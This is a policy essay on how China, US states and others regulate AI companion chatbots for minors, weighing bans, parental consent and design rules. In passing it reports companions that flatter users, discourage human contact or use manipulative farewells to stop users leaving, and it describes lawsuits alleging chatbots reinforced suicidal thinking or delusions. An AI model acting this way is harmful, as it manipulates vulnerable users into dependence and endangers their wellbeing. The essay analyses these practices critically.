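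One of the best-known lawsuits over a teenager's death concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant, rather than a virtual partner. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about suicide. The allegations don't prove that the chatbot caused his death, but if they are broadly right, a general assistant can become dangerous without taking on a romantic role.

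There is even less evidence on virtual relatives. No published study appears to have compared a virtual mother with an equally warm virtual teacher. The effect might also depend heavily on the child. A ten-year-old who sees her parents every evening might treat a virtual mother as a game, while one whose parents come home once a year might not. The second child could get the most comfort from it and also be the most likely to let it replace a parent.

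The evidence so far links harm more clearly to certain behaviour, such as discouraging human contact or refusing to let a user leave, than to a character being called a partner. Characters presented as partners may behave this way more often, which would give the ban some basis, but nobody has published the rates.

### Does a visible avatar add risk?

The draft applies to figures with a human appearance, which would make sense as a protection against dependence if a face made companions more absorbing. But the Han Kun lawyers suggest that text invites more emotional projection, so text companions may be the more absorbing kind.

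段 and colleagues don't hold this view consistently. Later in the same article, they argue that a realistic face, voice and expression give an algorithm an identity that users can recognise and trust, which significantly increases the risks of confusion and emotional dependence. Both effects could be real, since text might make it easier to imagine an ideal partner and a face might make it easier to believe in a particular person, such as a pop star or a dead grandfather. The lawyers offer no data on which effect is larger.

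According to Xin, people form relationships with AI mainly through a consistent character that has a long memory and responds to their feelings. Xin gives less weight to looks, and finds that digital humans tend to resemble people on the surface without seeming alive. That weakness may be temporary, because as animation improves, a face that reacts at the right moment could add something that text can't.

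The existing experiments show that a chatbot can influence people without a face. Kim and colleagues changed only written words, and the manipulative farewells in De Freitas's research also worked through words. Fang and colleagues compared text and voice versions of the same chatbot and found that voice at first seemed to produce less loneliness and dependence. The advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with a neutral voice. This gives some support to the idea that a more human form isn't always riskier, but the participants were adults and none saw an avatar.

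A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give teenagers the same AI study partner, with the same memory and replies, and add a moving human face for a randomly chosen half. After a month, they could compare how long each group chatted, how hard they found it to stop and how much time they spent with friends.

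## A ban, a guardian's consent or safer design

Even if companion relationships harm some minors, a ban is only one possible response. The law could leave the decision to parents, or let minors have companions but require companies to remove the harmful features. China's regulators began with parental consent and replaced it with a ban within four months.

### How consent became a ban

Article 12 of the CAC's December draft, in Geopolitechs' translation, required a guardian's explicit consent before a company offered a minor "emotional companionship services". It had no separate rule on virtual partners or relatives, so a father could have approved a virtual girlfriend for his 16-year-old son. The father could also have received safety alerts and summaries of his son's use, blocked particular characters and stopped payments. As 贾 and 龙 noted at the time, the draft's rules for minors also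 applied past 14, the age at which data law stops requiring a guardian's consent.

The draft didn't define emotional companionship. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) described the consent rule more broadly, as covering every interactive AI service for minors. The law firm published that summary on 1 April, nine days before the final text banned intimate relationships outright.

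The table compares the two versions of the Interim Measures, on the assumption that an AI friend is a form of emotional companionship but not an intimate relationship.

| Service | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual girlfriend for a 16-year-old | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| AI friend for a 16-year-old | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Allowed without it |
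| AI friend for a 12-year-old | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Allowed with a guardian's consent |
| Virtual daughter for a 75-year-old | Banned | Allowed |

The final text is stricter about roles but gives older teenagers more freedom in other respects. A 16-year-old, for example, no longer needs a parent's permission to have an AI friend. In December the agencies let families decide whether children could have virtual relatives but didn't let a 75-year-old decide for herself, and in April they reversed both positions.

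### The reasons for the change

When the final text came out, CGTN reported a CAC official's general reasons for the rules. The official wanted human-like AI to develop healthily, saw benefits in education and elderly care, and mentioned concerns about minors' mental well-being, data security and bias. These are reasons to regulate companions, but they don't explain why a parent's consent was no longer enough.

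Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, expressed similar aims in the official commentary on the December draft. Li wanted to prevent dependence and protect users' lives, and also cited the State Council's policy of speeding up the development of companion AI. The regulators' goals therefore seem to have stayed much the same, while their view of how to achieve them changed.

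*严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, makes a fuller case for the ban. It accuses companies of exploiting children's wish for someone to care about them. It warns that virtual partners waste study time, weaken social skills and leave teenagers unprepared for later heartbreak. It also complains that modes for minors are often a formality, with no compulsory identity check, and that teenagers can easily get round them.

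The complaint about minor modes may explain why the agencies gave up on guardian consent, since the same companies would have had to collect it. But it is an awkward argument for a ban, because a girl who can fake her mother's consent can probably also use her mother's identity number to pass as an adult, and the ban wouldn't help her if the company believed she was one.

Law professor Zhang Linghan told Chinese media that emotional investment in AI weakens people's ability to resolve conflicts and build deep relationships, Sixth Tone reported. That concern applies to users of any age, so it doesn't explain why adults may choose a virtual partner for themselves but parents may not choose one for a child.

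The consent rule would also have been awkward for companies, which would have needed consent from both the teenager and the guardian for some 16-year-olds' data. A ban on a few roles, with consent required only for children under 14, is easier for companies, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the agencies.

### What a ban achieves

The best argument for a ban is that it protects children whose parents aren't attentive. Under a ban, a mother who has never heard of AI companions doesn't have to read a consent form, choose settings or notice that her son is becoming withdrawn. A ban also gives companies and regulators a fairly clear rule. If an app tells a 14-year-old that it is her boyfriend, one screenshot may be enough to show a breach, and nobody has to prove that she became dependent.

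A ban also reduces the competitive risk for careful companies. Without one, a company that refuses to offer teenagers virtual partners may lose those users to a less careful competitor.

In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, South China Morning Post reporter Phoebe Zhang (2026) raises one of the main objections, arguing that restrictions address the misuse of AI superficially and that policymakers should find ways to support people who are looking for comfort. Zhang has tried AI lovers and understands their appeal, since they are attentive, remember details and almost always agree.

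The users in Zhang's article who mourn their companions seem to be adults affected by the wider closures, but the argument applies at least as well to a lonely 15-year-old, who doesn't gain a friend by losing her virtual boyfriend. This is a good reason not to rely on a ban alone, but a weaker reason to reject one, because a government can ban virtual partners for children and also pay for school counsellors. The Interim Measures also still let her talk to a supportive AI that doesn't play her boyfriend. In practice she may lose more than the law requires, because several companies closed friendly characters along with romantic ones.

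### Where minors might go instead

The other main objection is that a ban could push minors towards services with fewer safeguards. A teenager might borrow an adult's account, which would at least keep her on an app with crisis procedures. She might also use a foreign app that ignores Chinese rules, or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer, and create a virtual boyfriend herself. If she ran her own model, no company would check her age, remind her of the time or contact her parents if she threatened to hurt herself.

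The evidence from China is limited. After Doubao and Qianwen closed their companions, the users Sixth Tone reported on moved to other regulated services. There don't seem to be public figures on how many minors moved to unregulated ones.

A study of another kind of age restriction suggests that a ban could push users toward services that don't comply. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) examined American states that required pornography sites to check users' ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study measured searches by people of all ages, many of them adults who didn't want to show identification, so the figures can't be applied directly to teenagers and AI companions.

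A ban can reduce total harm even if some minors move to unregulated apps. Suppose 1,000 minors have virtual partners on regulated apps, and an unregulated app would do each of them three times as much harm. If 250 move to unregulated apps after a ban and the rest stop, total harm falls by a quarter, but if 400 move, it rises by a fifth. The ban reduces total harm only if fewer than a third move, or fewer than a tenth if unregulated apps are ten times as harmful.

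Those figures are invented, and they probably make the ban look better than it would be. They leave out any comfort lost by the minors who stop, and they don't account for differences among the minors. Those who seek out an unregulated app are likely to be the most attached, and may be the most vulnerable.

### When the guardian decides

The case for consent is that families differ and parents usually know their own children, so they can judge what suits each child, which an agency in Beijing can't do. A mother may see that her 17-year-old daughter treats an AI boyfriend as a joke with her friends, while her 14-year-old son would take an AI partner seriously. She can give consent for her daughter and refuse it for her son, and change her mind if something goes wrong.

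Requiring a guardian's consent only works if the guardian is available and reasonably well informed. The children most likely to want a virtual parent may be those whose real parents work in a distant city, and they would have to ask those parents for permission. A busy father may also approve a pop-up without reading it. Even if he tries the character for ten minutes, he can't know how it will talk to his daughter three months later.

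Requiring a guardian's consent is more troubling when the guardian is abusive. A 15-year-old whose father hits her might start telling an AI companion about it. Under the December draft, she would have needed a guardian's permission to use an emotional companion, and her father could have received a summary of her use, blocked the character and had her whole chat history deleted. A ban also takes the companion away, but it doesn't give an abusive parent a way to monitor the child.

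A consent requirement can lead companies to ban children instead. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act was supposed to involve parents by requiring companies to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Many companies, including Facebook, found it simpler to exclude those children. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd et al., 2011) found that many parents then helped their children lie about their age to get round the limit.

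Lawmakers could fix some of this by letting a school counsellor or another trusted adult consent when a parent can't or shouldn't. They could also give older teenagers more say. Neither change would make it easier to prove that the person consenting is who they claim to be.

### Safer design and the companies' income

Under a design approach, a 15-year-old could keep her AI companion, but the company would have to change how it behaves. The companion couldn't beg her to stay, act jealous of her friends or agree with everything she said. The same rules could protect adults and any minors whom an age check had missed. They would also apply to an AI "friend" that behaved possessively.

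The Interim Measures already contain much of this, so China has combined a ban with design rules. 段 and colleagues at Han Kun say the Measures target algorithms that manipulate users by simulating feelings, rather than emotional expression or human-like images as such. That describes the design rules well, but it fits the ban on virtual relatives less well, because a virtual grandmother would be unlawful for a child even if it never manipulated anyone.

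The main difficulty is that companies may earn more when users stay longer. Dong and Wang argue that companies deliberately build in flattery to keep users talking. They cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which AI that sided with users made them less willing to repair a damaged relationship. Participants also preferred the flattering AI and were more willing to use it again. A company that made its companion more honest might therefore lose customers, unless its competitors had to do the same.

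California's experience shows how hard it can be to put design rules into law. According to Xin, the first version of its companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving minors unpredictable rewards, like those of slot machines, or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there wasn't enough evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Legislators removed the clause, as well as a requirement for independent audits, which business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed as expensive and of doubtful benefit.

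Well-meant features can also backfire. China's December draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user talked explicitly about suicide. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden arrival in a private conversation could make things worse, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The final text instead requires companies to provide help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

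Regulators could make design rules easier to enforce by publishing tests. Singer and Sheehan explain that China often pairs a general regulation with a detailed technical standard, and that the national cybersecurity standards committee had already invited proposals for one on human-like AI. Such a standard might require testers to say goodbye to an AI companion 1,000 times and limit how often it responds by urging them to stay. In a Legal Affairs Reference interview, Xin called for principles that companies can turn into code and others can audit.

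Design rules seem the best foundation, because the experimental evidence on clinging and flattering chatbots is stronger than any evidence about particular roles. A ban on virtual parents and partners is a reasonable addition for a 10-year-old, since such characters have doubtful benefits and a young child would struggle to resist a manipulative one. For a 17-year-old, the ban's extra protection is less certain and the loss of freedom is greater.

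### Judging vulnerability by mental state

An age cutoff of 18 also leaves out vulnerable adults. Dong and Wang object that the Interim Measures sort users only into minors, adults and older people. Under China's Civil Code, whether someone can make legally binding decisions depends on mental condition as well as age. The EU's AI Act protects people with disabilities and some people in difficult social or economic circumstances, and Vietnam's AI law covers people who lack legal capacity.

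No age limit would have protected the 56-year-old man in an American lawsuit that Dong and Wang mention. He had a history of mental illness, and he killed his mother and himself. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

They propose a test like the checks banks make before selling someone a risky investment. Before a user could open a customised partner or an immersive role-play, the company would check the user's age, ask standard questions and look for signs of risk in their behaviour. A high-risk user with nobody to look after them might lose access to the most immersive features. Someone at moderate risk might get time limits and stronger warnings, while a low-risk user would get the ordinary service. The company would repeat the test if the user's behaviour changed sharply, and anyone who disagreed with the result could ask for a person to review it.

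The proposal would catch some people an age limit misses, but it would also require companies to assess their customers' mental health. Dong and Wang would forbid companies to use the results for advertising profiles or pricing, and wouldn't treat the test as a medical diagnosis. Even so, a list of a company's loneliest users would be valuable to the company and dangerous if leaked. Users who badly wanted a virtual partner would soon learn which answers to give, and companies would have little reason to make the test hard to cheat on, since they would lose income with every high score.

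Under the proposed wording, users with mental health problems would name a contact person, and the company would need that person's consent before offering emotional companionship. But Dong and Wang also say that the contact should help with warnings and decisions, not restrict access. These two statements conflict if, for example, a woman with depression names her brother and he refuses consent.

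Dong and Wang don't propose lifting the ban for minors, but their reasoning makes a single cutoff at 18 harder to defend, because a 17-year-old with close friends may be in much less danger than a 40-year-old in a crisis. A fixed age is still far easier to apply, and it doesn't require anyone to answer questions about their state of mind.

### What other places require

Lawmakers and companies elsewhere have used all three approaches. The table gives the main rules. The Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a bill with support from both parties.

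| Rule | What it covers | Age | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | Extra duties for users known to be under 18 | For minors: a notice that they are talking to AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual material | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | AI that remembers users, asks about feelings unprompted and keeps up personal conversations | All ages | A notice at the start and every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | In force since 5 November 2025 |
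| GUARD Act, US Senate | Chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship or therapy | Under 18 | A ban, backed by age verification | Introduced in October 2025; still a bill in February 2026 |
| Australia's industry codes | Companion chatbots, among many other online services | Under 18 | Age checks to keep minors away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm | In force for companion chatbots since 9 March 2026 |
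| EU AI Act | AI systems generally | No fixed age | No exploiting of age-related vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm; users must know they are dealing with AI | Ban on exploitation since February 2025; notice since August 2026 |
| Character.AI's own policy | Open-ended chat with its characters | Under 18 | No access | Introduced by 25 November 2025 |

Suppose a 15-year-old wants a virtual boyfriend that never says anything sexual and responds properly if she mentions self-harm. California and New York would allow it if she received the required notices. Australia's codes would probably allow it too, because they restrict harmful material rather than relationships. The EU's AI Act would allow it unless it exploited her age in a seriously harmful way. The Interim Measures forbid it, as the GUARD Act would.

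The GUARD Act would go further than China in one respect, because its definition, as introduced, mentions friendship. It could therefore bar a 15-year-old from having an AI best friend, which Chinese law probably allows. Character.AI's policy was broader still within its own app, ending teenagers' open-ended chats with every character, including friendly and educational ones. The company offered them other ways to use its characters, such as guided stories. In January 2026, Meta announced a pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls.

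In the US, the CHAT Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would also require a parent's permission before a minor could use a companion chatbot. The European Parliament voted in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if a parent agrees. That resolution isn't binding, but it is among the closest proposals outside China to the CAC's abandoned December rule. 段 and colleagues reported in April that some members of the Parliament also wanted to classify AI companions as "high-risk", which would bring stricter checks before a product reached the market. European regulators can already use data law, as Italy's data protection authority did when it fined the company behind Replika five million euros.

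Enforcement also differs. In New York only the attorney general can sue, for up to 15,000 dollars a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. California lets injured users sue for their actual losses or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is higher. Users must show real harm, which Xin says can include a worsening mental state or a diagnosable psychological injury. A parent who found only that a companion had skipped one of its three-hour reminders would probably have no case.

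### Choice in America, relationships in China?

Xin concludes from these laws that the American approach treats users as rational individuals who can decide for themselves once they know they are talking to a machine. The law therefore steps in mainly when someone's life is in danger. The Chinese approach, in Xin's view, treats users as vulnerable and as part of a network of family and friends, so it limits the product itself. Xin and colleagues continued the criticism of the American approach in a July report, *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?", 2026).

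The thesis describes New York's law well, since the law requires notices and a response to suicidal thoughts and leaves almost everything else to the user. The thesis also fits what happened to California's clause on addictive rewards. China's Article 8 forbids companies to flatter users, including adults, into a dependence that damages their real relationships. Neither American state law has an equivalent. Just Security makes a similar contrast, describing the Chinese rule as targeting emotional dependency itself, regardless of what a chatbot says.

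But Xin's comparison relies mostly on the December draft, which differs from the final text. The draft required a guardian's consent for minors, and because consent is a procedure, that rule fitted Xin's description of America better than that of China. The ban that replaced it supports the thesis much more strongly, but several other changes count against it. The agencies dropped the rule on human takeover of conversations and the ban on virtual relatives for older people. They also narrowed the requirement for separate consent to train AI on users' conversations. The draft applied it to all conversations, while the final text, in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, applies it only to those that contain sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that the agencies would soften this rule because it would be a major blow to AI companies.

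The final Measures therefore leave much of the choice to adults. A 30-year-old in Shanghai can have a virtual husband as long as the company labels it as AI, reminds her of the time and lets her leave. Xin associates this kind of procedural protection with America.

American law is also less uniform than the thesis suggests. The GUARD Act would impose a substantive ban on AI companions for minors. In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill close to a ban, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other serious harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying its broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. SB 243 itself limits sexual content for minors, and a teenager can't waive that limit by clicking a notice.

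Lawsuits can also challenge a product's design. In the Florida case over the death of Megan Garcia's son, as 段 and colleagues explain, the judge let claims about Character.AI's design proceed under product liability law and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as automatically protected speech. The case later settled, but a company that can be sued over a dangerous design can't safely assume that a notice is enough.

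Constitutional law may explain part of the difference that Xin attributes to beliefs about human nature. Xin mentions American rulings that treat computer code and a platform's choice of content as speech, which make it risky for legislators to regulate how a chatbot talks. A Californian senator could share the CAC's view of lonely teenagers and still prefer a notice to a ban, because a court is less likely to strike down a notice.

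Singer and Sheehan draw a distinction that fits these exceptions better. China's government tells companies in advance what to build and checks whether they have done so, while California gives companies more choice and lets injured users sue afterwards. The two systems also borrow from each other. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese policymakers follow American laws closely and often adapt parts of them, which may be why both places have notices and timed reminders. If Congress passed the GUARD Act, a 15-year-old in Los Angeles would face much the same ban as one in Shanghai, though the borrowing would be harder to trace.
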